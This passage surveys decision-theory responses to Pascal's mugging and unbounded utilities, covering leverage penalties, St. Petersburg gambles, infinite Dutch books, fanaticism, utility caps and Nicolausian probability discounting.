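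The agent then can't say that paying is better than refusing, so the theorem undermines both the mugger's argument and the agent's ability to choose anything else. De Blanc considers the assumption about perceptions the most questionable, because it is like caring about how one's family appears rather than about the family itself. The theorem also wouldn't apply to an agent that ruled out some computable environments or whose utilities no computer could calculate. Bounding the utility function may be the simplest solution, though it has drawbacks.

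### Do opposite possibilities cancel?

The usual reply to Pascal's Wager is that for every god who rewards belief, there might be another who punishes it. A victim of the mugging could similarly suppose that someone else will give him 10¹⁸ happy days for refusing.

With finite numbers, however, Pascal is safe only if the two possibilities balance almost exactly. Suppose the chance of receiving the days is 10⁻¹⁶ if he pays and 1% lower if he refuses. The difference is 10⁻¹⁸, which makes paying worth 1 util, exactly what the wallet is worth to him. If the mugger promises 10³⁰ days instead, the two probabilities must agree to within one part in 10¹⁴. *Pascal's Muggle* argues that they wouldn't balance this closely, because the mugger's promise to reward payment is at least slight evidence about what he will do.

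Hiller and Hasan give the best defence of this reply. In their dialogue, a stranger points out that the mugger has drawn Pascal's attention to one remote possibility but not to its counterparts, such as the possibility that another magician in the alley will reward Pascal for declining. The mugger's word doesn't help him much either. Someone with unlimited powers would hardly need to ask for a wallet, so his request is evidence that he has no such powers.

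This last point makes both kinds of magical reward less likely, but Pascal's decision depends on the difference between them. Hiller and Hasan say he has no reason to assign a greater total value to the possibilities on one side, and their stranger admits that if he did, he should perhaps accept. It seems bold to claim that all these possibilities balance exactly just because one can't tell which side has the greater value. If the difference favoured refusing, Pascal would keep his wallet, but only because of his beliefs about other magicians.

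### Hanson's penalty for leverage

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a reason why the probability should fall as fast as the promise grows. If the fate of N people depends on one person's decision, very few people can be in that person's position. Someone with no other information should therefore assign a probability of roughly 1/N to being the one who decides. The expected value of a promise to save N people is then about one life, however large N is.

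Even with this "leverage penalty", one life for $5 would be a bargain. *Pascal's Muggle* imagines a victim who haggles the mugger down to a penny for a five-hundredth as many lives and leaves happy with the deal. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the penalty for complexity, and he expects the combination to also make expected utilities converge.

The drawback is that the victim may ignore overwhelming evidence. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 1 followed by a googol of zeros. When the victim refuses, the mugger opens a fiery portal in the sky. She can now accept that he has remarkable powers, but not that her $5 will save so many people. To overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, she would need more than a googol bits of evidence. At a million bits a second, her eyes would supply about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits in a century. Long before the evidence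 was strong enough, she would be more likely to be hallucinating than to be seeing proof of his claim.

She would also have to reject ordinary science. If a colleague found simple equations that explained dark energy perfectly but implied that our descendants could use it to create a googolplex of people, she would have to conclude that the equations were wrong. Yudkowsky calls such a person a "Muggle", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

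The penalty causes less trouble with smaller numbers. Suppose the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived are responsible for a future containing 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. *Pascal's Muggle* puts the prior probability of being in such a position at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes only 226 bits of evidence, which someone can get by looking around and seeing that she lives on Earth.

The victim might also pay after seeing the portal while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying. If the portal is a billion times more likely to appear when he is telling the truth than when he is lying, seeing it raises her probability that he is truthful from 1/N to a billion divided by N. Her $5 then saves a billion lives on average, so she pays. How much she will pay depends on the strength of his evidence and not on the number of lives he names, which seems an improvement.

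Yudkowsky is uneasy about this. If he saw the sky open, he would conclude that something was wrong with his prior and would rethink it instead of multiplying it by a billion. He admits that this is incoherent, but thinks it is reasonable for someone who can't work out all the implications of his beliefs. The mugger would have to show him the evidence, though, and couldn't just ask him to imagine it. Yudkowsky regards the problem as wide open.

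Hanson's argument that few people can decide the fate of many others also fits Yudkowsky's mugger better than Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the happy days to Pascal himself. Yudkowsky suggests applying the penalty to causal influence in general, which might cover Bostrom's case, but the penalty then no longer rests on Hanson's argument alone.

### Correcting unreliable estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people shouldn't take rough estimates of value literally. GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* uses the example of a beer-rating website that in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

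Karnofsky treats the mugger's offer in the same way. Suppose experience suggests that the values of one's acts follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone now estimates that paying the mugger is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X too. Bayes's rule weights each figure by one over its variance, so the corrected value is

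(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

This is about 0.1 for X = 10 and about 0.01 for X = 100, so a larger promise is worth less. Karnofsky finds this intuitive, since a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3 people.

The result relies on the bell curve, which makes extreme values extraordinarily improbable. Under this prior, the chance that an act is worth more than 10 is already below one in 10²³. For a promise of 10¹⁸, hallucination would be a better explanation of any evidence the mugger could show, so Karnofsky's reasoner has the same problem as the Muggle. A prior based on program length gives extreme values much more probability and doesn't produce this correction. Karnofsky himself trusts his formal model less than his intuition that rough estimates deserve less weight.

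### Planning for one's own mistakes

Pascal might also protect himself by planning for errors in his own estimates. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), his friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is preying on people with unbounded utilities, and Pascal decides to bind himself to a plan for the next day. If he were sure to judge each mugger's honesty correctly, the best plan would be to accept every offer that looked good at the time.

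But a small error matters a great deal here, because a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ can make an offer good and one of 10⁻¹⁹ can make the same offer bad. In Arnauld's first example, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, given how they look, and the other half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random. Whatever he guesses, the average chance of honesty is therefore about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The mugger asks for his estimate and then promises enough days to make the offer seem worth 1.5 utils:

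| Pascal's estimate | Days promised | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.75 utils |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | About 7,500 utils |

Pascal should therefore plan to pay only the muggers who seem less honest. When his estimate of the chance that a mugger is honest is unusually low, it is probably too low, and the mugger has promised him more days to make up for the low estimate.

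Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and always use the average. Arnauld agrees, but replies that Pascal's judgment is worth something, so he should adjust his probabilities somewhat and may adjust them by the wrong amount. In a more realistic model, Pascal is as likely to overestimate a probability tenfold as to underestimate it tenfold, which still makes him too optimistic on average. For example, if the true probability is 10⁻¹⁵ and he is equally likely to estimate it as 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁴, his average estimate is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

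The best plan in this model again scales down surprisingly high estimates and scales up surprisingly low ones. It can protect Pascal from muggers who offer only slightly more than the wallet seems to be worth. But the correction is always finite, so the mugger can overcome it with a larger promise. Russell thinks this kind of planning may be more useful to people estimating the benefits of a speculative project when nobody is adjusting the numbers to persuade them.

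### Causal, evidential and updateless victims

Bostrom's mugging works equally well on followers of CDT and EDT. If the mugger is honest, paying him causes the reward, so followers of both theories multiply the probability of 10⁻¹⁶ by the reward of 10¹⁸. Hájek and Jackson's survey of the literature on Pascal's Wager, *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, accordingly sets aside the difference between the two theories.

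EDT and CDT disagree if the mugger says that his boss has already predicted whether Pascal will pay. Suppose the boss granted Pascal the 10¹⁸ days yesterday if she expected him to pay today. Under EDT, he should pay if paying raises his probability of having received the days by more than 10⁻¹⁸. Under CDT, he should refuse if he is certain that he can't influence what she did yesterday. But if he thinks there is more than one chance in 10¹⁸ that his choice determines whether he gets the days, he should pay under CDT too. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, this kind of doubt changes what he should do under CDT only if it is above one in a thousand, whereas the mugger can make any doubt sufficient by promising more days.

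An updateless agent also considers how her policy affects the number of muggers she meets. If she would pay, frauds may hear about it and come to her. Suppose she gives the original mugger a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and later ones no chance, and each mugger takes 1 util from her. The policy of paying is then worse than refusing if it attracts more than 99 extra frauds.

The mugger can overcome this with a larger promise, because what she can lose is limited and what he can promise isn't. If she has 20,000 happy days left and the frauds could take all of them, she should still be willing to pay for a promise of more than

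20,000 / 10⁻¹⁶ = 2 × 10²⁰ days

This assumes that the probability she assigns to the mugger being honest doesn't fall as the promised payoff grows, so she needs the same kind of prior as everyone else to be safe.

Refusing on principle doesn't solve the problem of threats either, because some extortionists can't be deterred. If an expected-utility maximiser has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of meeting such an extortionist, who will destroy 10¹⁸ happy days unless she pays, her policy of refusing loses her 100 utils on average.

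An updateless agent can lose her wallet to someone who admits that she will get nothing for it. Suppose a stranger tries Nesov's counterfactual mugging on her. He says that a coin landed tails, asks for her wallet, and claims that on heads he would have given her 10¹⁸ happy days if he had predicted that she would pay on tails. If her prior gave his story a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being true, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 50 utils, minus about 1 for the wallet. Demski's lizards, who might reward an updateless agent in a world she knows she isn't in, influence her in the same way.

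### Does the mugger exploit Pascal?

Pascal gives up a wallet he could have kept at no cost, and he almost certainly gets nothing in return. In this respect he resembles the buyer in the Adversarial Offer. But once that buyer has paid, he agrees that his box is worth less than he paid for it. Pascal still thinks he made an excellent deal as he walks away, would have planned the same choice in advance, and welcomes Arnauld's warning that he will lose his wallet again tomorrow.

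The mugging is not a money pump. Pascal's loss isn't certain, and by his own estimate he gains on average. The mugger also knows whether he can do magic, and a money pump doesn't allow the exploiter private information like this.

It is still an alarming way to live. If Pascal accepts the same offer every day for 50 years, he will hand over about 18,000 wallets for an expected gain of about 1.8 million utils, but the chance that even one of the muggers is honest is less than two in a trillion. Hájek and Jackson add that he doesn't need to wait for a mugger. Any stranger might secretly be willing to reward him on the same terms, so unless other possibilities outweigh this one, he should walk up to people and give them his wallet.

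Someone who thinks Pascal has made a mistake can blame his probabilities or his rule for using them. If a chance of 10⁻¹⁶ is far too high, he has misjudged the evidence, and maximizing expected utility isn't at fault. If the chance is reasonable, the objection must be to what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that for any sure benefit and any nonzero probability, there is some finite benefit so great that getting it with that probability is better than getting the sure one.

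People don't always object to acting on tiny chances. In an example that Hájek and Jackson take from another philosopher, a warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives. She will release it in exchange for a wallet, but only if it snows in Los Angeles next week. Snow there is astronomically unlikely, yet paying her seems more reasonable than paying the mugger. Hájek and Jackson doubt that a cutoff for ignoring small probabilities is enough to distinguish the two cases.

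## Sure losses for agents with unbounded utilities

Pascal doesn't regret giving the mugger his wallet, because by his own estimate he got a good deal. But unbounded utilities can also lead an agent into losses that it considers mistakes, some of them certain.

### The St. Petersburg gamble

The St. Petersburg gamble pays $2 if a fair coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if it does so on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, ask how much a ticket is worth to Lin, who values every dollar equally. She ranks gambles with finitely many possible results by expected value. She also prefers one gamble to another if it is sure to do at least as well and might do better.

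This gamble has infinitely many possible results, so Lin starts with a shortened version that pays nothing unless heads comes within the first n tosses. Its expected value is

1/2 × $2 + 1/4 × $4 + … + 1/2ⁿ × $2ⁿ = $n

The full gamble never pays less than the shortened one and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than $n to her. This holds for every n, so the gamble is worth more than any finite sum.

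The ticket isn't worth an infinite amount, though. Suppose Lin has something she values more than any sum of money, such as true love. The gamble will pay a finite sum, so she is sure to be better off keeping what she has. The ticket therefore has no fair price, because anything Lin gives up for it is either too little or too much.

A real seller couldn't offer this gamble, because he would need unlimited funds. If he could never pay more than 2³⁰ dollars, about $1.07 billion, the ticket would be worth only $31. But Bostrom's mugger claims he can supply any finite number of happy days. Suppose he promises Pascal a St. Petersburg gamble with happy days as prizes. Pascal thinks there is a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the mugger is honest, so the version shortened to n tosses is worth n × 10⁻¹⁶ days to him. If n is large enough, that is more days than Pascal could have left, so he should give them all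 up for the gamble.

### Swapping one ticket for another

Lin owns a St. Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger offers to swap it for ticket B, for the same gamble with a different coin, and to add $100. The trip to meet him costs $50. Lin thinks the tickets are equally good, so she expects to come out $50 ahead and sets off. When she arrives, she learns that B's first heads came on the fourth toss, so B is worth $16. She still doesn't know what A will pay, so A is worth more to her than $116. She refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer.

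She would have done the same whatever B paid, because B was sure to pay a finite sum. She could have worked this out before she left. However the coins land, she ends up with $50 less than if she had stayed at home.

An agent who looks ahead would stay at home, but Russell and Isaacs describe a version in which she loses money too. The stranger will visit Lin unless she pays him $50 to stay away. If he comes, he will tell her what A pays and then offer her B in exchange for A and $100. Lin foresees that she will accept, because whatever A pays, B will be worth more to her than that sum plus $100. If she lets him come, she will therefore end up with B and $100 less. She would rather have A and $50 less, so she pays him to stay away, even though she could have kept both A and the $50 by letting him come and refusing the swap.

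This is a money pump, since Lin knows all the offers in advance and is certain to lose $50. Like Eva, who paid not to see the light, she pays to avoid information because she knows what she would do with it. But the scheme against Lin doesn't need a predictor. The stranger doesn't need private information either, since a public announcement could tell Lin and the stranger what A pays.

He could also charge far more than $50. Once Lin knew what A paid, she would give $1,000,000 for B as readily as $100. If he names that price for the swap, she will pay him almost $1,000,000 to stay away. He never has to hand over ticket B, and even a tiny chance that B is genuine would make her want the swap.

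### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

The decision theorist Leonard Savage described a businessman who is thinking of buying some property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. Savage concluded that he should buy it without waiting for the result. This is the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition.

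Russell and Isaacs extend the Sure Thing Principle to questions with infinitely many possible answers, each with a positive probability. Under their Countable Sure Thing Principle, an agent that likes B at least as much as A given each answer must like B at least as much as A overall. If it also strictly prefers B given at least one answer, it must strictly prefer B overall.

Lin's preferences violate this principle. Given any particular toss on which ticket A's first heads comes, A pays a finite sum and Lin prefers B, so the principle requires her to prefer B overall. But given any particular toss on which B's first heads comes, she prefers A, so the principle also requires her to prefer A overall, and she can't prefer each ticket to the other.

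The same difficulty arises with any gamble that is better than everything it could pay, such as the St. Petersburg gamble. A lottery in which every prize is a St. Petersburg ticket is equivalent to holding one ticket. Suppose we replace those prizes with the sums a ticket might pay, each with the probability it has in the gamble. Every prize is now worse, so the lottery must be worse. But the new lottery is the St. Petersburg gamble, which would then have to be worse than itself.

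Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for accepting Savage's principle also support theirs. People who violate either one can end up paying to avoid information or refusing the advice of a better-informed friend who wants the same things. Questions with infinitely many answers are also ordinary. For example, before someone looks out of a window, there is no finite list of everything she might see.

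Gustafsson likewise notes that his defence of expected utility needs a further condition to cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and Lin's preferences violate that condition too. So it is hard to use money pumps to defend expected utility in finite cases while ignoring the one that works against Lin.

*Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell 2020) proves that no agent with unbounded real-valued utilities can satisfy the countable principle. Agents with bounded utilities satisfy it, and so can agents who think some outcomes infinitely better than others, as long as there is no endless series in which each outcome is infinitely better than the last. But Russell and Isaacs say they aren't sure what to think, because some preferences that require unbounded utilities seem perfectly reasonable.

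### McGee's Dutch book

In 1999, Vann McGee constructed a Dutch book against people with unbounded utilities. It uses infinitely many bets on when a fair coin will first land tails. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, give these figures for the first few bets:

| | Never tails | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
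| Bet 1 | −$1 | $3 | | | |
| Bet 2 | | −$4 | $9 | | |
| Bet 3 | | | −$10 | $21 | |
| Bet 4 | | | | −$22 | $45 |
| Bet 5 | | | | | −$46 |
| All bets | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

Every bet has a positive expected value. The first is worth $1.50, because the probability that the coin never lands tails is zero. The second is worth 1/4 × $9 − 1/2 × $4 = $0.25, and each later bet is worth half as much as the one before. The first n bets together are worth just under $2. But anyone who takes all of them loses $1 whatever happens.

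Someone who takes only the first ten bets wins $3,069 if the first tails comes on the tenth toss, loses $1 if it comes earlier, and breaks even if it comes later. Her chance of winning is 1 in 1,024, so the prize is worth about $3 on average. With more bets, the prize grows about as fast as her chance of winning it shrinks. But if she takes every bet, there is no last bet to provide the prize, so she loses $1 no matter when the first tails comes.

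Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne reply with a story about Eve. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve can eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden, which she values more than any amount of apple. Whatever she does with the other pieces, she is better off eating the first one, because a single piece can't make the difference between a finite number and an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, but if she eats them all, she is expelled.

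If Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, she has no best plan. Any finite selection would be better with one more piece, and any infinite selection gets her expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she isn't required to take a piece just because taking it is better whatever else she does. When every plan is worse than some other, choosing one of them isn't a fault. McGee's victim is in the same position. She should take some finite number of bets, and although one more would always be better, she isn't required to take them all.

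In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky compares McGee's bets to an offer to name any positive whole number and receive that many dollars. No number is the best one to name, but that is no reason to leave with nothing. Neel Krishnaswami objected in the comments that expected values are useful because people can add them up across separate decisions. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument can no longer rely on adding them this way, and must also accept that a rational agent can be open to a Dutch book.

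Russell and Isaacs point out that this defence doesn't help Lin. When the stranger offers to visit, she has only three plans: pay him to stay away, let him come and keep A, or let him come and swap. None is better than the second, in which she keeps A without paying anything. Lin's case has infinitely many possible outcomes, but she always has a plan that no other plan beats, and she doesn't follow it.

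Arntzenius and colleagues also offer a defence for people who decide one step at a time. Suppose lottery officials have set the values of two tickets so that, whatever either one is worth, the other is worth more on average. For example, if the first is worth $4, the second has a 3/7 chance of being worth $8 and a 4/7 chance of being worth $2, for an average of about $4.57.

The officials tell a player what the first ticket is worth. She pays one cent to receive the second ticket's value minus the first's. The officials then erase her memory of the first value and tell her the second. She pays another cent to receive the first ticket's value minus the second's. The two transfers cancel out, and she has lost two cents.

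On their view, she chose rationally both times and lost only because she couldn't bind herself to a plan. This is the time-slice reply, and as Russell and Isaacs note, it has nothing to do with infinity.

### Endless offers

If a trader could exploit anyone with infinitely many offers, however sensible their preferences, then being exploitable in this way would not show that an agent's preferences are irrational. Gustafsson considers a trader whose offers keep adding to the agent's money, say by $1 each. She can stop at any point and keep what she has, but if she accepts every offer, she has to return all her gains and pay the trader $1. Each offer seems worth accepting, so it looks as if anyone who prefers more money to less will lose $1.

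Agents with bounded utility can face this problem too. Yudkowsky describes someone whose utility can never exceed the equivalent of $1. She could swap 50 cents today for 75 cents tomorrow, then swap that for 87.5 cents the day after, and keep swapping forever without collecting anything.

Gustafsson answers that foresight protects the agent. Suppose rationality required her to accept every offer. At the first offer, she would know that accepting would lead her to accept all the others and lose $1, whereas refusing would cost her nothing. She should therefore refuse, so rationality can't require her to accept them all. He argues that, under a slightly stronger assumption about foresight, rationality doesn't even permit her to accept them all.

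It is harder to say when she should stop. She could plan to stop after a million offers, but she would then have no reason to refuse another. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should refuse the first offer. She would miss out on a sure gain, but he doesn't count that as exploitation, because she wouldn't have paid for anything she could have kept for free.

His argument relies on the offers ending when she refuses one. Eve doesn't have this protection if she decides about the pieces one at a time. If she expects to take all the later pieces whatever she does now, refusing the first won't keep her in the Garden, so she might as well eat it. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that it would then be rational for her to take every piece. Foresight doesn't help Lin either, since it leads her to pay the stranger.

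### Better and worse infinite Dutch books

Some Dutch books with infinitely many bets may still reveal a fault in the victim. In another of Arntzenius and colleagues' examples, the archangel Gabriel thinks God is equally likely to choose any of infinitely many planets, so he considers each choice infinitely unlikely. Satan offers him a bet on every planet. For planet n, Gabriel pays $2 if God chooses it and receives $1/2ⁿ if God doesn't. He likes each bet, but if he takes them all, he is certain to lose $2 on one and win less than $1 in total on the others.

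Gabriel's beliefs violate countable additivity, the rule that if no two events on a list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities, even if the list is infinite. Richard Pettigrew argued in 2020 that such losses don't show that rationality requires countable additivity, since McGee's bets can exploit people who obey it.

In *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, Lopez-Wild replies that this dismissal is too quick. He discusses a version of McGee's bets in which each bet is worth $1, so the first n bets are worth $n, yet the whole package loses $1. This can happen only because the stakes grow without limit. He cites an unpublished theorem by the statistician David Freedman about packages in which the running total of wins and losses stays within a fixed limit. Such packages can exploit people who violate countable additivity, but not people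 who obey it.

Gabriel's running total stays between −$2 and $1, so he could have avoided his loss by having better probabilities. McGee's victims and Lin have nothing wrong with their probabilities, and would have to change their utilities to avoid a sure loss.

### Stochastic dominance against fanaticism

Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, shows that the conflict Lin faces extends beyond her rule of maximizing expected value. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Even most critics of expected utility agree that people should prefer the dominant gamble.

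Russell combines this with a principle he calls Negative Reflection, which says that if one option isn't better than another given any possible answer to some question, it isn't better overall. He proves that anyone who accepts both principles must reject fanaticism about tiny chances of enormous benefits.

Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, gives a simple version of the proof, which uses two St. Petersburg gambles that pay in happy lives. If fanaticism is true, someone can design a gamble that is better than any finite number of lives. The prize for a first heads on toss n just has to be so large that a 1/2ⁿ chance of it is better than n lives for certain. Now add a second gamble with a separate coin and one extra life in every prize:

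1. The second gamble stochastically dominates the first, so it is better.
2. Whatever the second gamble turns out to pay, it will be a finite number of lives, and the first gamble is better than that.
3. By Negative Reflection, the second gamble isn't better than the first, which contradicts step 1.

The proof doesn't use expected utility, so any other fanatical theory has the same problem. Kosonen adds that a fanatic who gives up Negative Reflection but keeps stochastic dominance is open to the same kind of money pump as Lin. The alternative is to give up stochastic dominance, perhaps by claiming that it matters which coins decide the prizes, not just how likely each prize is.

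Russell also finds a conflict between stochastic dominance and Separability, the principle that people can ignore whatever their choice doesn't affect when they compare options. His example involves happy lives on Earth and in a distant galaxy, but it works equally well with lottery tickets. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads, on toss n, and also tosses a bonus coin once. Three kinds of ticket pay as follows, in dollars:

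| Ticket | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| X | 1 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 |
| Y | 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 | 1 |

Ticket W has a 1/2 chance of paying $2, a 1/4 chance of paying $4, a 1/8 chance of paying $8, and so on. Tickets X and Y each have the same chances of paying $1, $3, $7, and so on. By stochastic dominance, W is better than either, even after a 50-cent fee.

A trader could use this against someone who owns X and Y. The owner pays the trader 50 cents to swap X for a W ticket, and another 50 cents to swap Y for a second W ticket. The two W tickets together pay 2 × 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars, the same as X and Y together, so the owner loses $1 however the coins land.

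She makes only two trades and learns nothing between them. She could avoid the loss by considering both tickets at once, but then how she ranks W and X would depend on what else she owns, which would violate Separability.

She might keep Separability only for gambles with finitely many outcomes, where it is consistent with stochastic dominance. But Russell shows that this restricted principle, together with stochastic dominance, implies fanaticism if good outcomes in one place can always make up for bad ones elsewhere. He also suspects that any good reason to accept the restricted principle is equally a reason to accept the general one.

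## What it costs to cap utilities or ignore tiny probabilities

Pascal could keep his wallet, and Lin could keep her $50, if they cared less about enormous prizes or ignored tiny chances of winning them. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that such changes create other problems.

In the story, God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Each later swap he offers multiplies the years by ten and the chance of working by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

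A shorter chain has the same effect. Suppose she starts with a ticket for one happy day, and each swap multiplies the number of days by ten and the probability by 0.9:

| Swaps | Happy days | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 100 | 81% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 35% |
| 22 | 10²² | 9.8% |
| 44 | 10⁴⁴ | 0.97% |

Each swap looks attractive because it multiplies the ticket's expected number of days by nine. But together, the 44 swaps replace one guaranteed day with about a 1% chance of 10⁴⁴ days.

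Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such prospects must have at least one of these features:

- **Recklessness:** any sure prize is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough one. (This is nearly the same as fanaticism.)
- **Timidity:** in some cases, no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a slight drop in the probability of winning it.
- **Non-transitivity:** one prospect can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

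If a theory isn't timid, some larger prize always makes up for a slight drop in probability. A long enough series of such ticket swaps brings the probability arbitrarily close to zero. If the theory is also transitive, it ranks the last ticket above the first, so it is reckless.

The woman could give up transitivity by preferring each ticket to the one before it while preferring the first to the last. Her preferences would then form a cycle, like those of the candidate with three contracts. The devil could use Gustafsson's version of the dean's scheme to make her pay for the ticket she started with.

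### Putting a cap on utility

An expected-utility maximizer can avoid recklessness by capping utility. Suppose nothing can be worth more to Pascal than a million of his wallets. If he assigns probability p to the mugger keeping his promise, the offer is worth at most p × 1,000,000 wallets, however many happy days the mugger promises. Pascal therefore keeps his wallet whenever p is below one in a million. His own estimate of p is 10⁻¹⁶, so the offer is worth at most a ten-billionth of a wallet to him.

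Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) points out that capping utilities doesn't stop the mugging entirely, because even a tiny chance of reaching the cap is worth something. But the mugger can't take everything Pascal has unless he keeps coming back. A more believable mugger could also take more. If Pascal thought there was one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would keep his promise, Pascal would pay up to 1,000 wallets.

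Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition requires a cap on utility if gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, so a cap is not an arbitrary addition to expected utility theory. Without one, some version of the St. Petersburg gamble has infinite expected utility. Any chance of playing it, however small, is better than a modest sure prize, but continuity requires the prize to be better when the chance is small enough. A cap also protects Lin from the ticket swap.

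But the cap protects Pascal only if he is certain it is right. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if he maximizes expected utility when he is unsure what is valuable, any confidence in a reckless theory makes him reckless too. Suppose he is 99% sure of the cap but gives a 1% chance to the view that every happy day counts equally. If he measures both on the same scale, a promise of 10²⁰ days is worth at least 0.01 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 10²⁰ = 100 wallets to him.

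### What a capped agent passes up

Suppose the dying woman's utility rises by one for each happy day up to a million, then stops. She accepts the first six swaps, which give her a 53% chance of a million days. She refuses the seventh because it would reduce that chance to 48%. She would refuse even 10¹⁰⁰ days if the devil's offer lowered her chance by only one in a billion.

Her utility could instead keep rising, ever more slowly, towards its cap. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in an earlier version of their paper, consider someone who is already very close to the cap after 10¹⁰ happy years. She has to choose between two bets on a fair coin:

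| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | One hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | Two hours of misery |

The additional happy years are worth almost nothing to her, so she chooses A to avoid a 50% chance of one more hour of misery.

Such a limit might make sense for one person's own life, if happiness eventually became boring, but it is harder to defend for the value of saving lives. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a machine with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make it save ten times as many, but with a 1% chance that the new part fails, in which case the machine saves 999. This is clearly an improvement. Each further change multiplies the number saved by ten again, but saves one fewer person if the part fails. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and it saves nobody if the part fails.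 Anyone who thinks the original machine was at least as good as this one has to say which change made things worse.

A cap can also make a decision depend on events that the agent can't influence. In an example adapted from Francis's *Summary* of the paper, the value of saving lives stops rising at a million, and a rescuer has two options:

| | 50% chance | 1% chance | 49% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
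| Option A | 1 million saved | 1 million saved | None saved |
| Option B | 10 billion and 1 million saved | None saved | None saved |

With the cap, A is worth 510,000 lives and B is worth 500,000, so she chooses A. But the million people saved in the first column under A live in a distant galaxy, where someone else will rescue them whatever she does. If that person had decided not to try, A would give her a 1% chance of saving a million people and B a 50% chance of saving 10 billion, so she would choose B.

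Kosonen shows that capping utility can mean favouring prospects that are better for no one and worse for some people. She gets this result by combining the cap with total utilitarianism, which measures the value of an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being.

For example, suppose there are a million people and total value is capped at a million happy days. One policy gives each person one happy day for certain. The other depends on a single coin toss, giving each person 2.1 happy days on heads and nothing on tails. The coin toss gives each person 1.05 days on average, so they all prefer it if they value every day equally. But the first policy is certain to reach the cap, while the coin toss reaches it only half the time. The capped theory therefore ranks the first policy higher, though it is worse in expectation for every person. Kosonen gives a separate argument for people who dislike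 risk, and adds that ignoring small probabilities can lead to the same kind of result.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Probability discounting leaves utilities unbounded and changes the probabilities instead. Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting* quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton's 2019 rule of treating small probabilities as zero before maximizing expected utility. Monton named it after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested in 1714 that people should neglect very unlikely cases. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, Pascal ignores the mugger's promise and keeps his wallet.

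A rule of ignoring tiny probabilities gives different results depending on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose someone ignores any outcome with a probability below one in a billion, and the devil offers her a year of happy life for certain. She could describe this as one outcome with a probability of 1, or as a trillion slightly different happy years, each with a probability of one in a trillion. Under the second description, she would ignore every outcome and treat the offer as worthless.

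Small risks that add up cause a similar problem. A driver's chance of dying on any one trip is far below 1 in 1,000, so by this rule she needn't wear a seatbelt. But *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100, and suggests she judge the habit of wearing a seatbelt instead of each trip. She must then decide which choices to group together. According to *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023), any procedure for deciding which unlikely outcomes to keep is either fanatical itself or leads to cyclic preferences.

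Beckstead and Thomas suggest an improved rule called tail discounting. The agent ranks a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes, except to break ties. An outcome is extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is no higher than the threshold. This rule doesn't depend on how finely she divides the outcomes.

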